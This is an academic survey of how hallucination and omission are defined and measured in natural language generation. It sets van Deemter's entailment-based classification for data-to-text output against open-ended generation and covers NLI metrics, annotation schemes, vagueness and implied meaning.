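# Evaluating the veracity of language models: do data-to-text definitions of hallucination extend to open-ended generation?

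## Data-to-text generation, open-ended generation and the question of veracity

Natural language generation is the branch of computer science that studies how machines produce text. One of its ongoing concerns is veracity, the degree to which a text tells, as van Deemter put it in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (2024), "the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth". A text can include something it should not, which researchers usually call a hallucination, or leave out something it should have conveyed, which they call an omission. Well-written text can have either fault, and van Deemter thinks good style makes matters worse because readers take a well-written falsehood more seriously than a clumsy one.

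Researchers wrote some of their most exact definitions of hallucination for data-to-text systems, which only turn structured data into sentences. People who use language models often give them no data. They ask a question or request an essay and expect the model to supply the content. It is far from obvious that the older definitions apply to the resulting text.

### Two tasks

In data-to-text generation a system receives structured data, such as a table or a set of facts, and has to express it in words. Van Deemter's running example has three facts about a restaurant x, where the sign ∧ means "and":

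Type(x) = Restaurant ∧ Food(x) = Italian ∧ Price(x) = Low

A good output is "x is an affordable Italian restaurant". An evaluator judges it by comparing it with the given facts. Adding "vegetarian" would introduce a claim that matches none of the facts, and dropping "affordable" would omit one of them. The evaluator doesn't need to know anything else about x, even whether it exists.

The same comparison works on real data, though they are messier. Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2017), in *The E2E Dataset*, collected more than 50,000 descriptions of restaurants, which crowd workers wrote from short lists of attributes. One list is for Loch Fyne, a family-friendly restaurant with French food at less than £20. A worker described it as a family-friendly place "providing wine and cheese at a low cost", which omits the French food and adds wine and cheese. (The workers saw pictures instead of written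 attributes, so the cheese may have come from an illustration.) In a random sample of 50 descriptions, Novikova and colleagues found that 22% left something out and 18% added something. Some of the omissions were deliberate, because workers could skip whatever they thought unimportant. Researchers still use the dataset, and *Impact of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks* (2026) reprints an entry in which the human writer described a cheap pub with English food as serving Tuscan beef at £10.50. A reader needs only the list and the description to find each of these discrepancies.

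Open-ended generation starts from a question or instruction that does not contain the content of the answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three models in May 2025 for the title of first author Adam Kalai's dissertation. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave a title about boosting and online algorithms and the year 2002. A DeepSeek model gave one about algebraic methods, from Harvard in 2005, and a Llama model gave one about learning and playing games, from MIT in 2007. None gave the correct title or year, and none had searched the web.

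The prompt contains only a name and a request, so it cannot be used to judge these answers. Because it does not support even the correct title, a rule that counts every unsupported statement as a hallucination would count that title as one too. The evaluator has to check the answers against another source, here the dissertation itself or a library's record of it, and the task does not specify which source to use. This is a small inconvenience for a dissertation title. For a political essay, van Deemter doubts that anyone could settle objectively what is true or how much the essay ought to include.

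The distinction between data-to-text and open-ended generation depends on the task and has little to do with the type of system. A large language model that puts a table into words is doing data-to-text generation, and van Deemter holds that the older analysis applies to it almost unchanged. Even a question may contain the information needed to check the answer. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials, which anyone can refute by counting the letters in the prompt.

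### Entailment, and the models that test for it

Comparing a sentence with a set of facts is mainly a matter of logic. A statement A entails a statement B (A ⊨ B) if B must be true whenever A is true. The three restaurant facts entail "x is an Italian restaurant", because that sentence must be true whenever all three facts are. A contradicts B if A entails the negation of B (A ⊨ ¬B), so the two cannot both be true. The facts contradict "x is an expensive restaurant". Two statements are logically independent if knowing whether either one is true does not determine whether the other is. The facts are independent of "x is a vegetarian restaurant", because they do not determine whether x serves meat, and knowing whether it does would not determine its cuisine or price.

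Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of making this kind of judgement about ordinary sentences. An NLI model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and returns the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. A premise can be neutral towards a hypothesis without being logically independent of it. For example, "x is an Italian restaurant" is neutral towards "x is an affordable Italian restaurant" because it does not specify the price, but the second sentence entails the first. To detect this entailment, one has to swap the premise and hypothesis and run the model again.

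*Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* (Dušek and Kasner, 2020) gives an example in which the premise is the generated sentence "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." For the hypothesis that Blue Spice is located in the riverside, the model returned probabilities of 0.97 for entailment, 0.02 for neutral and 0.01 for contradiction. For the hypothesis that Blue Spice is a pub, it returned 0.04, 0.09 and 0.87. A place that admits children may still be a pub, so the correct label is neutral, but the model gave contradiction the highest probability. Perhaps its training text seldom associated pubs with children. The error does not affect Dušek and Kasner's test, which only checks whether entailment is the most probable of the three labels, but it would matter to anyone who wanted to distinguish a contradicted fact from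 a missing one.

That model had learned the task from MultiNLI, a corpus of 433,000 sentence pairs described in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017). Annotators read a sentence and wrote three new ones: one that was definitely correct about the situation, one that might be correct, and one that was definitely incorrect. They were told to rely on the original sentence and on "what you know about the world". For 40,000 of the pairs, four more people then chose a label, and the majority of the five votes decided. All five agreed on 58% of these pairs. They disagreed, for example, on a pair with the premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and a hypothesis about enjoying cheese too much to give up dairy. The majority chose neutral, and one annotator chose entailment. An NLI label therefore records what most people would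 conclude from a sentence, which in easy cases is also what the sentence logically entails.

### Faithful and factually correct

Suppose the data is out of date and the Italian restaurant now serves sushi instead. The three facts still entail "x is an affordable Italian restaurant", but the sentence is now false. Entailment from the input ensures faithfulness, which means that a given reference source supports everything in the output. The reference source is whatever information the evaluator checks against, and it may be wrong. Factual correctness means that the output's claims are true in the world, whether or not a given source contains them. Van Deemter notes that truth in the real world plays no part in the data-to-text analysis. The input stands in for it, so "the whole truth" means everything in the input and "nothing but the truth" means nothing beyond it.

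*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which faithfulness to a source and truth conflict. A language model receives the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and is asked where Holmes lives. It replies that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. A researcher in summarisation might call this a hallucination, because the reply contradicts the source. A researcher in open-domain question answering, where questions come without a document, might disagree, because the reply is true. If the model had answered "221B Baker Street", both judgements would be reversed, because that answer is faithful to the passage but false of any actual resident of London. One could dispute the summarisation researcher's judgement, since a sentence about a fictional character arguably makes no claim about real addresses.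 But that objection concerns what the passage means, and doesn't settle the researchers' disagreement about what the reply should be checked against.

News summaries supply the case of a statement that is correct and unfaithful. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. One article, on the race for mayor of London, never mentions the year of the election. The journalist's own summary placed it in 2016, and so did a summary from an early GPT model. Both were right, and under the definition that Maynez and colleagues used, both had hallucinated, because the document did not support the date. (The GPT summary also introduced a Conservative MP named Zac Goldwin, who does not exist.)

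Maynez and colleagues measured how often such additions are true by having trained annotators check summaries of 500 articles. More than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinations. Most of these added to the article rather than distorting it, and over 90% of the additions were erroneous. An unfaithful statement from those systems was therefore very probably false, so evaluators who measured faithfulness also learned most of what there was to know about factual correctness. There is no reason to expect this to hold for models with more factual knowledge. Among the summarisers in the study, those with prior training on large amounts of text already had the highest share of true additions.

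Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, adopt the distinction between factuality and faithfulness but report that some researchers treat the source itself as the "fact", which makes the two terms equivalent.

### How "hallucination" changed its meaning

Ji and colleagues trace the word "hallucination" to computer vision, where it had a favourable sense and described programs that sharpened a blurred image by filling in plausible detail. It became a criticism when applied to text. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, used it for translations "completely untethered from the source material". In summarisation it came to cover smaller errors, down to a single unsupported date. Both uses presuppose a source. Maynez and colleagues (2020) contrast summarisation and data-to-text generation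 with open-ended tasks such as story writing, which "requires the model to hallucinate text". They therefore treated hallucination in open-ended text as part of the task rather than a fault.

Data-to-text definitions of hallucination became inadequate once people began asking language models factual questions. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives two definitions. A closed-domain hallucination occurs when a model is instructed to use only a given context but makes up information that is not in it. An open-domain hallucination is a confident but false statement about the world, made without reference to a given context. A true statement that is missing from the given context is therefore a hallucination only under the first definition. To measure open-domain hallucinations, OpenAI had to create its own reference source by collecting material that had been flagged as not factual, reviewing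 it, and writing a corrected set "where it was possible to do so". The released version of GPT-4 scored 29 percentage points higher than its predecessor at avoiding closed-domain hallucinations and 19 points higher at avoiding open-domain ones. The two gains are not directly comparable because they count different things.

By 2025, hallucinations could be defined simply as plausible falsehoods, as Kalai and colleagues do, though they mention a common rival definition on which a hallucination is output not grounded in the training data or the prompt. The meaning of "extrinsic" changed too. Ji and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. For Kalai and colleagues, an extrinsic hallucination contradicts the training data or external reality, so a lack of support is no longer enough to make an output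 an extrinsic hallucination.

The original sense of hallucination is still common in human evaluation. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò et al., 2025) reviews 64 human evaluations of hallucination from papers published between 2019 and 2024. Checking the output against the input was by far the most common method, and only seven papers used external knowledge. This is partly due to the choice of tasks, since 31 of the evaluations dealt with summarisation and only six with question answering. More worryingly, for eleven papers the reviewers could not tell what the annotators had checked the text against.

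A report that one system hallucinates less than another means little without a stated reference source and criterion. In data-to-text generation the task supplies both, which allowed van Deemter to classify hallucinations and omissions by entailment between input and output. Such a definition takes the input as its premise and tests for entailment in both directions. It separates contradiction from missing support. It also assumes that people or NLI models can tell what follows from what, and that the output comes from the input in a single step. In open-ended generation the input does not contain the content to be checked, so the definition loses its premise, and it is not clear in advance how much of the rest still applies.

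## Hallucination and omission as entailment between input and output

Van Deemter combined two earlier analyses into one classification of errors and compared both with a third. The first, by Dušek and Kasner, checks for entailment between input and output in both directions. The second, by Ji and colleagues, separates output that contradicts the input from output that the input merely fails to support. The third, by Thomson and Reiter, sorts errors mainly by the kind of word that is wrong. The three analyses group the same outputs differently.

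### Three earlier analyses

Dušek and Kasner consider a generated text correct if it mentions all the input facts and nothing else. The text contains a hallucination if the input does not entail it, meaning that the input could be true and the text false. It contains an omission if the text does not entail the input, meaning that the text could be true and the input false. A text can contain both. With the input from the previous section (an Italian restaurant with low prices), "x is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" contains a hallucination and "x is an Italian restaurant" contains an omission.

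Ji and colleagues classify what the output adds or changes, but not what it omits. In one of their examples, a dialogue system has to describe the Pickwick hotel, which has moderate prices. Saying the hotel is in a high price range is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the input. Saying it is in San Diego is an extrinsic hallucination because the input gives no location. In another example, a table lists 18 wins and 5 losses for the Houston Rockets basketball team. Reporting the record as "18-4" is an intrinsic hallucination. The claim that Houston has won six of its last seven games is extrinsic, though it might be true.

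Maynez and colleagues had earlier distinguished intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations by where the content comes from. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the source, and an extrinsic one adds material from elsewhere. One of their systems summarised the article on the London mayoral race and called Sadiq Khan a former mayor. The article mentions both Khan and the office but does not confirm that he had held it. Maynez and colleagues therefore counted the phrase as intrinsic, although under Ji and colleagues' definition it is extrinsic unless something in the article contradicts it. Annotators found intrinsic hallucinations in 17% to 20% of the system summaries, but these may not all contradict the source. Van Deemter used Ji and colleagues' later definition, which translates directly into logic.

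Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, worked with longer texts, namely computer-written reports of basketball games that averaged 289 words. Annotators marked each error and put it in one of six categories:

- an incorrect number
- an incorrect name, including places and days of the week
- an incorrect word of any other kind
- a context error, which leads readers to a false conclusion because of the surrounding text
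- a statement that the annotator cannot check, or could check only with great effort
- any other error

In their sample report, Marc Gasol scores 18 points, "leading" the Memphis Grizzlies, and Isaiah Thomas "added 15 points". "Leading" is an incorrect word, since a teammate scored 24. "Added" is a context error because it implies that Thomas scored his 15 points for the Grizzlies, when he scored them for the other team.

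Three crowd workers annotated 21 reports by three neural systems, and their combined annotations contained 418 errors. Of these, 184 were incorrect numbers, 105 were incorrect names, 80 were other incorrect words and 19 were context errors. Only six were uncheckable statements. The categories depend partly on how the annotator corrects the text. If a report gives Lou Williams the 30 points and six rebounds that belong to Solomon Hill, an annotator can mark one wrong name or two wrong numbers. Thomson and Reiter asked annotators to choose the option with fewer errors.

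Thomson and Reiter's annotators marked statements that were false in the real world, whether or not they were in the data. The systems had no information about future games, so any sentence about a team's next opponent was a guess, but annotators would accept it if it was correct. Thomson and Reiter wanted to allow likely inferences, for example that a Grizzlies home game took place in Memphis. They also found the rule more practical, because an annotator who knows basketball doesn't have to check whether a familiar fact was in the input. Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan (2023), in *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text*, add that some systems draw on free-text reports or the whole internet, which makes it almost impossible to specify what information they used.

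The uncheckable statements resemble extrinsic hallucinations, and how likely they are to be false depends on who wrote them. Thomson and colleagues report that those written by neural systems were almost always false. When they had 40 reports by human journalists annotated in the same way, they found 3.25 uncheckable statements per report, compared with about one for the neural systems. They attribute the higher number to the journalists' first-hand information and knowledge of past games. The journalists also made about 1.6 other errors per report, such as writing that a player was on court for 43 minutes instead of 34.

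*Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) uses a scheme that keeps the broader distinctions but drops those between kinds of word. Annotators label each faulty passage as an incorrect fact, not checkable, misleading, or other.

### Four outputs under three schemes

Van Deemter applied the three analyses to four possible outputs for the affordable Italian restaurant. The labels in brackets are alternatives that van Deemter considered.

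| Output | Dušek and Kasner | Ji and colleagues | Thomson and Reiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| "x is an Italian restaurant" | omission | no label | no label |
| "x is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" | hallucination | extrinsic | incorrect word (or not checkable) |
| "x is a veggie restaurant" | hallucination and omission | extrinsic | incorrect word |
| "x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant" | hallucination and omission | intrinsic | no label (or incorrect name) |

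Dušek and Kasner group "x is a veggie restaurant" with "x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant", since both add some information and omit some. But the veggie description could be true of the restaurant in the input, while the Norwegian one would lead a customer who wants pasta to avoid a restaurant that serves it.

Ji and colleagues' categories do separate those two outputs, but they give the same label to "x is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" and "x is a veggie restaurant". The first description contains everything in the input plus one unsupported detail, while the second contains only that detail.

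Thomson and Reiter's categories also group the two veggie descriptions together, since the same word is at fault in both. The labels Van Deemter assigns under their scheme are debatable. "Norwegian" seems to be an incorrect word if it is not an incorrect name, so it should have some label. And because Thomson and Reiter's annotators mark only what is false in the world, they would have to find out whether x serves meat before counting "veggie" as an error. The same problem arises with numbers. Van Deemter supposes that the input gives a temperature above 22 degrees and the output is "above 21", "above 23", "below 25" or "below 22". He takes it that Thomson and Reiter would call all four incorrect numbers, but "above 21" is true whenever the input is true.

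### Van Deemter's classification

The synthesis starts from two yes-or-no questions. Let I be the input and O the output. Does I entail O, and does O entail I? There are four combinations of answers:

0. I ⊨ O and O ⊨ I. Input and output match.
1. I ⊨ O but O ⊭ I. The output is too weak.
2. I ⊭ O but O ⊨ I. The output is too strong.
3. I ⊭ O and O ⊭ I. Neither follows from the other.

Dušek and Kasner's two checks can give these four results. Adding Ji and colleagues' distinction requires a third check, whether the input contradicts the output (I ⊨ ¬O). If the input and the output are each consistent, this can happen only in class 3, where neither entails the other. An input that entailed both O and ¬O would be inconsistent. If the output entailed the input and the input entailed ¬O, the output would entail its own negation, so it would be inconsistent too. Class 3 therefore splits into 3a,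 where the input does not contradict the output, and 3b, where it does.

Some generated texts have no content or contradict themselves. In classical logic, every statement entails a tautology, which is a statement that is true whatever the facts, such as "x is Italian or not". A tautology is therefore too weak for any input with content. Van Deemter puts tautologies in class 1b and other outputs that are too weak in class 1a. A self-contradictory statement, such as van Deemter's example "x is a veggie steak restaurant", entails everything, so it is too strong for any consistent input. These statements go in class 2b, and other outputs that are too strong go in class 2a.

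By the formal definition, the veggie steak description in class 2b omits nothing, even though it mentions neither Italian food nor low prices. The description contradicts itself and so entails everything, including those two facts. It is therefore better to test an output for consistency before testing it for omissions.

The full classification separates categories that earlier ones merged. Dušek and Kasner's combined label "hallucination and omission" covers both 3a and 3b. Ji and colleagues' extrinsic hallucinations include both 2a and 3a.

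Distinguishing outputs that are too weak from outputs that are too strong helps developers because different systems tend to have different faults. Huidrom, Belz and Lorandi (2024), in *Differences in Semantic Errors Made by Different Types of Data-to-text Systems*, found that rule-based and template-based systems made the fewest semantic errors. Neural systems that were not large language models covered the data better but made more errors. Systems based on large language models mainly needed to reduce superfluous content, which makes an output too strong.

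Some newer taxonomies contain similar distinctions under other names. *HAD* (2025), which introduces a set of hallucination detectors, lists contradiction with the input, baseless information, omission of information and contradiction within the output. It counts all of them as hallucinations, so a hallucination rate based on this taxonomy would include texts whose only fault is omission.

### The classes as ranges of temperature

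To illustrate the classes, suppose the input gives a temperature between 20 and 30 degrees Celsius, and the output gives its own range. Each range is the set of temperatures that would make the statement true. One statement entails another exactly when its range lies inside the other's, and two statements contradict each other when their ranges have no temperature in common. Van Deemter gives the example of 25 to 35 degrees, which partly overlaps the input's range, so neither statement entails the other and they don't contradict each other. Changing the output's range illustrates the other classes.

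| Class | Relation of the ranges | Output for an input of 20 to 30 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0, matched | equal | 20 to 30 |
| 1a, too weak | the output contains the input | 15 to 35 |
| 1b, tautologous | the output covers the whole scale | any temperature |
| 2a, too strong | the input contains the output | 22 to 28 |
| 2b, self-contradictory | the output is empty | above 28 and below 22 |
| 3a, independent | the ranges partly overlap | 25 to 35 |
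| 3b, contradictory | the ranges are disjoint | 35 to 40 |

The overlapping range shows how a text can contain both a hallucination and an omission without contradicting the input. "Between 25 and 35" rules out 22 degrees, which the input allows, so it adds information. It allows 33 degrees, which the input rules out, so it also omits information. If the temperature is 27, the input and the text are both true.

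Van Deemter describes class 3a as logical independence, but that term is slightly too strict. An input of "above 22" and an output of "below 25" belong in 3a because neither entails the other and both can be true. However, they are not fully independent, because they cannot both be false. Any temperature that is not above 22 must be below 25. The ranges 20 to 30 and 25 to 35 are fully independent, since a temperature of 10 degrees makes both statements false. This distinction makes no difference to an evaluator, who takes the input as given.

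Restaurants work the same way if one replaces temperatures with possible restaurants. "Italian" picks out one set and "vegetarian" another, and the two overlap.

### Why "Norwegian" contradicts "Italian"

The set for "Norwegian" is harder to place. A restaurant could serve both lasagne and salted cod, and nothing in the meaning of the two adjectives prevents it. If one writes the facts as Italian(x) and Norwegian(x), they are perfectly consistent. To derive a contradiction, one needs a further premise that no restaurant is both:

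for every y, ¬(Italian(y) ∧ Norwegian(y))

This premise is implicit in the notation Food(x) = Italian. The equals sign gives x exactly one kind of food, so Food(x) = Norwegian cannot also be true. Whoever designed the data format chose this restriction, and it need not apply to an English sentence about a Norwegian restaurant. Without the premise, "x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant" moves from 3b to 3a, alongside "x is a veggie restaurant".

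Premises can also turn an unsupported output into a contradictory one. An evaluator who believed that every Italian restaurant serves meat would say that "veggie" contradicts the input. Likewise, "veggie steak" is contradictory only if steak has to be meat. The temperature ranges contradict each other only if a place has one temperature at a time, a premise nobody is likely to dispute. An evaluator therefore has to decide what else to assume before they can distinguish precisely between contradiction and missing support.

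### Testing for entailment with an NLI model

Dušek and Kasner turned their definition into an automatic metric by using the MultiNLI model from the previous section, without further training, to check entailment between the input and the output. In the Blue Spice example, the input has two facts: Blue Spice is a pub, and it is in the riverside area. The output says that readers can take their children to Blue Spice, by the riverside, and does not mention a pub. The metric works in three steps.

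1. *Turn the facts into sentences.* An NLI model compares texts, so a template converts each fact: "Blue Spice is a pub" and "Blue Spice is located in the riverside". Where no suitable template exists, there is a general one of the form "The [predicate] of [subject] is [object]".
2. *Check for omissions.* The generated text is the premise, and each fact in turn is a hypothesis. The fact about the riverside passes and the fact about the pub fails, so the metric reports an omission.
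3. *Check for hallucinations.* All the fact sentences joined together are the premise, and the whole generated text is the hypothesis. The model returned 0.11 for entailment, 0.17 for neutral and 0.72 for contradiction. Entailment is not the most probable label, so the metric also reports a hallucination.

The result is "omission and hallucination", with a confidence score of 0.04, the lowest of the entailment probabilities (the one for the pub). The omission check identifies the missing fact, but the hallucination check takes the text as a whole and does not locate the unsupported words, which here are the ones about children.

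The facts do not rule out children, so the correct label in the last step is neutral, but the model again predicted contradiction. Automating van Deemter's full classification would require a model that avoids this mistake, because dividing class 3 depends on distinguishing neutral from contradiction.

Dušek and Kasner tested the metric on two collections of system outputs. On E2E, the restaurant data described in the previous section, they compared the metric's verdicts on 13,230 outputs with those of a script that searches for handwritten patterns. Agreement was 91.1% on the four labels and 93.3% on only whether the text was correct. With the general template alone, agreement on the four labels fell to 84.6%. On WebNLG, a more varied dataset of facts about people, places and works, they compared the verdicts on 2,230 outputs with crowd workers' ratings and found over 75% agreement.

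They then re-examined 100 disagreements from each dataset. On WebNLG, the metric was right in 42 cases and the crowd workers in 51, and in the other seven both were wrong or the answer was unclear. On E2E, the metric was right in 45 cases and the script in 34, and in another 18 both were wrong or the answer was unclear. (The published E2E counts add up to only 97.) The script's errors included not recognising "for all the family" as meaning family-friendly. The crowd workers sometimes marked down accurate sentences for being clumsy. Some of the metric's errors came from awkward templates. It classified "Aenir is written in English" as a hallucination because the template for this book's language read "One of the languages of Aenir is English language".

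If the metric was right in 45% of all E2E disagreements, its true accuracy with four labels would be about 95%. That estimate assumes that the metric and the script were never wrong together, which Dušek and Kasner could not check because they looked only at disagreements. In a smaller test, the metric correctly separated good texts from faulty ones 97.8% of the time on 400 expert-annotated outputs from variants of a single system. Its accuracy was only 70% on 200 descriptions by human writers, which varied much more in wording. Today's language models also write with more variety than the systems of that period, so the 70% figure may better indicate how the metric would perform on their output.

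### Errors in longer texts

Thomson and Reiter (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, report on a competition to find errors in basketball reports, which are much longer than the one- or two-sentence E2E descriptions. Four teams took part, with 60 annotated reports for training and 30 for testing. The best fully automatic entry, from Charles University and Pompeu Fabra University, found 69% of the errors, and 76% of the passages it flagged were real errors. Much like Dušek and Kasner's metric, it first turned the data into simple sentences. For each sentence of the report, it then selected the most similar of these and used a language model to find errors. A team from Laval University did better on both measures, with 84% and 88% respectively, by having a person review automatic suggestions.

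No automatic entry found any context errors. The Charles and Pompeu Fabra program could not have found one because it examined each sentence separately, and the sentence about Isaiah Thomas is misleading only because it follows the one about the Grizzlies. Van Deemter requires the evaluator to interpret each sentence in context, including any metaphor or implied meaning, before testing for entailment, which a program that reads one sentence at a time cannot do.

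The automatic entries all missed the same 84 of the 622 errors in the test reports. Thomson and Reiter judged only 27 of these to be simple, such as one player's statistics under another's name. Another 26 involved comparisons between teams. One report had the Nets "out-scoring the Kings 28-28", which is self-contradictory and so belongs in class 2b. Fourteen were in phrases such as "the only other Net to reach double figures", which has to be checked against the whole team's scores and the players the report has already mentioned. Eleven more depended on data from other games. Most of these errors fit easily into van Deemter's classes, so the difficulty is in detecting them rather than defining them.

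### Amount, topic and severity

The classes record whether information is missing or added, but not how much. For an input of 20 to 30 degrees, "between 19 and 31" and "between −50 and 50" are both classed as too weak, though the second is much less informative. One could compare the widths of the ranges, but most data have no such natural measure. Van Deemter points out that "x is a Norwegian restaurant" is in the same class as "x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant", although only the shorter sentence leaves out the price.

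The problem grows with the length of the text. One false statement makes a whole text contradict its input, if the input covers that point. Thomson and colleagues compared three basketball systems and found averages of 24.3, 18.8 and 16.8 errors per report. Classifying each report as a whole would presumably label nearly all of them contradictory and hide the differences between the systems. Correcting all but one of the errors in a report might not change its class.

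The classes also don't record whether the output is on topic. "The cat is on the mat" is logically independent of the facts about the restaurant, so van Deemter has to put it in the same class as "x is a veggie restaurant". Ji and colleagues come closer to addressing topic when they describe extrinsic hallucinations in data-to-text generation as extra information "irrelevant to the input". But their own example, the Rockets' recent run of wins, is relevant to a report on a Rockets game and is only missing from the table.

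Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, considers a summary of a medical consultation. Wrongly recording that the patient was vomiting could lead to the wrong treatment, while wrongly recording that the patient's wife was vomiting probably would not, even though both errors could be in the same logical class. Reiter concludes that a system with more hallucinations may be preferable if fewer of them are damaging. Van Deemter would agree that medical significance needs further categories, and regards the logical classes as the part of an analysis that applies to any subject.

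### The assumption that the output should express everything

The two-way check counts every missing fact as an error. Dušek and Kasner note that this is appropriate only when the system must put all the input into words. If the system has to select some of the facts, they recommend checking only for hallucinations. If the selected facts are available separately, an evaluator can instead run both checks against them.

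Most basketball reports could not pass the two-way check. Thomson and colleagues observe that a text of 300 words cannot convey 1,000 data points, let alone a million, so omission in Dušek and Kasner's sense is inevitable. They say that whether a report includes the most useful information "is not an accuracy issue". On their view, a definition of accuracy for such texts should not require the output to entail the input.

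Dropping that requirement makes the test easy to pass. Maynez and colleagues used entailment in one direction to choose, from four systems' summaries, the one that the article most probably entailed. This raised the share of faithful summaries to 31.5%, from 26.9% for the best single system. They warned that a system could exploit such a measure by copying the first sentence of the article, since a document always entails its first sentence. They therefore recommended also comparing the output with a human-written summary, which gives some indication of what the output should have included.

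## Vagueness, background knowledge and implied meaning in the entailment test

The restaurant examples relied on the assumption that Price(x) = Low entails "x is affordable". Most readers would accept this, though a student and a surgeon may disagree about which restaurants are affordable. Van Deemter's classes depend on many such judgements, which are difficult even when the evaluator has the complete input. They would be just as difficult for an open-ended answer, even if the evaluator had a perfect source to check it against.

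### Vague words

Van Deemter asks whether "It's a warm day" follows from an input that gives the temperature as above 22 degrees Celsius. Suppose a reader calls a day warm if the temperature is at least θ degrees. The input entails the sentence if θ is 22 or less, but not if θ is 25, because the temperature could be 23.

In terms of the ranges in the previous section, a reader with a θ of 18 would find the sentence too weak, since it allows 19 degrees, and report an omission. A reader with a θ of 25 would find it too strong and report a hallucination. A third reader, who thinks warm days start at 18 degrees and anything above 28 is hot, would put the sentence in class 3a, because the two ranges only partly overlap. All three agree on what the input means. The developers of a weather system could make the labels consistent by fixing θ in their guidelines, but the public might still use "warm"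 differently.

Distances cause the same problem. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, studied short "highlights" that language models wrote from hotel descriptions. They had 19 to 22 usable judgements for each of 120 highlights. Annotators tended to agree on blatant errors and to disagree on subtler ones, such as whether 10 km is "close" or whether a pool table counts as a pool. The researchers used the percentage of annotators who saw an error rather than a majority vote. This suits vague words because it shows when readers are divided.

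They then checked how well automatic scores correlated with that percentage. The entailment score of a recent NLI model had a correlation of 0.67, only slightly better than the 0.63 for counting the words that the highlight and the description share. Older NLI models reached at most 0.18. They gave nearly every highlight an entailment probability close to 0 or 1, so their scores could hardly reflect a divided opinion.

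Some words have two fairly exact meanings instead of one vague one. Thomson and Reiter found that annotators disagreed about the sentence "The Bucks' frontcourt did most of the damage" because some took a basketball frontcourt to be three players and others two. A glossary did not always help, since annotators who already knew the word might not look it up.

### Figurative and indirect language

A weather report for a sunny day might use the phrase "wall-to-wall sunshine". Van Deemter points out that an overly literal evaluator would put this in class 3a, because the input doesn't mention any walls. An evaluator who understands the metaphor would judge that the report matches the input.

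NLI models are much worse at recognising what a text implies than what it states. *Entailed Between the Lines* (Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues, 2025) calls an entailment explicit if it follows from the wording and grammar, and implied if the reader needs a further step, such as using world knowledge or interpreting a figure of speech. In one example, Kim reads some peer reviews and then "had to go stuff himself with cheesecake", which implies that Kim found the reviews unpleasant and ate more cheesecake than people usually do.

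Havaldar and colleagues trained four copies of one language model, each on a different standard NLI dataset, and tested them on both explicit and implied entailments. The copy trained on MultiNLI, the corpus behind Dušek and Kasner's metric, recognised 97% of the explicit entailments and 53% of the implied ones. Two other copies also recognised about half of the implied ones, and the best, trained on examples that people had designed to fool models, recognised 71%. One likely reason for the gap is that the training data contain few implied entailments. The researchers estimate that these make up less than 4% of the entailments in MultiNLI.

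However, some of the test's answers are debatable. In one item, two colleagues are leaving work on a Friday. Teresa asks whether Alicia wants to hang out later, and Alicia replies, "I could do with a stiff drink." The dataset labels "Alicia hopes to spend time with Teresa later" as entailed, but Alicia might prefer to drink alone. A model that answers "neutral" may be applying a stricter standard, so the low scores partly reflect a difference in how entailment is defined.

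People also disagree about such cases. Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, discuss a premise about an organisation that "hopes to bring on another 25 or 35 people" when its new building opens. Some annotators thought this entailed that the building already had a waiting list, and others chose neutral. Jayaweera and Dorr argue that such disagreements often reflect legitimate readings and that a majority vote discards them. They propose that NLI systems first detect an ambiguity, then write out each reading and test it separately. They could not try this because they had no dataset labelled by type of ambiguity.

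Idioms add a difficulty because an evaluator has to know whether an expression exists before deciding what it means. *FFE-Hallu* (2026) tested language models as judges of Persian idioms and proverbs. GPT-4.1 frequently mistook invented expressions for real ones that didn't fit the context. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with human annotators more often.

### Background knowledge and probable additions

A reader commenting on Reiter's essay gives an example in which the input lists type 1 diabetes and the output calls the patient insulin-dependent. The commenter does not consider this a hallucination, but would if the input listed type 2 diabetes and did not mention insulin. The two judgments differ because of a medical premise that neither input contains. Evaluators cannot avoid all such premises. The commenter notes that they have to assume, for example, that a patient has exactly one heart.

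Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, created a separate category for sentences that need outside knowledge. Let D be the source document, E the evaluator's knowledge of the world and s a sentence in a summary. They call s "Out-Dependent" if the document alone does not entail it but the document and the outside knowledge together do:

D ⊭ s, and (E ∪ D) ⊨ s

Their example is an article about the golfer Jack Nicklaus, who collected a sixth green jacket in 1986. A summary gives him six wins in the Masters Tournament. The article supports this only for readers who know that the Masters winner receives a green jacket. Ding and colleagues criticise an earlier annotation scheme that relies on what a "generic hearer" would understand, because real annotators differ in culture and expertise.

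They labelled 2,044 sentences from summaries by several models and found that about 9% were Out-Dependent. For comparison, about 6% of GPT-5's sentences were hallucinations. A measured hallucination rate could therefore depend as much on how evaluators treat outside knowledge as on how many plain errors the model makes.

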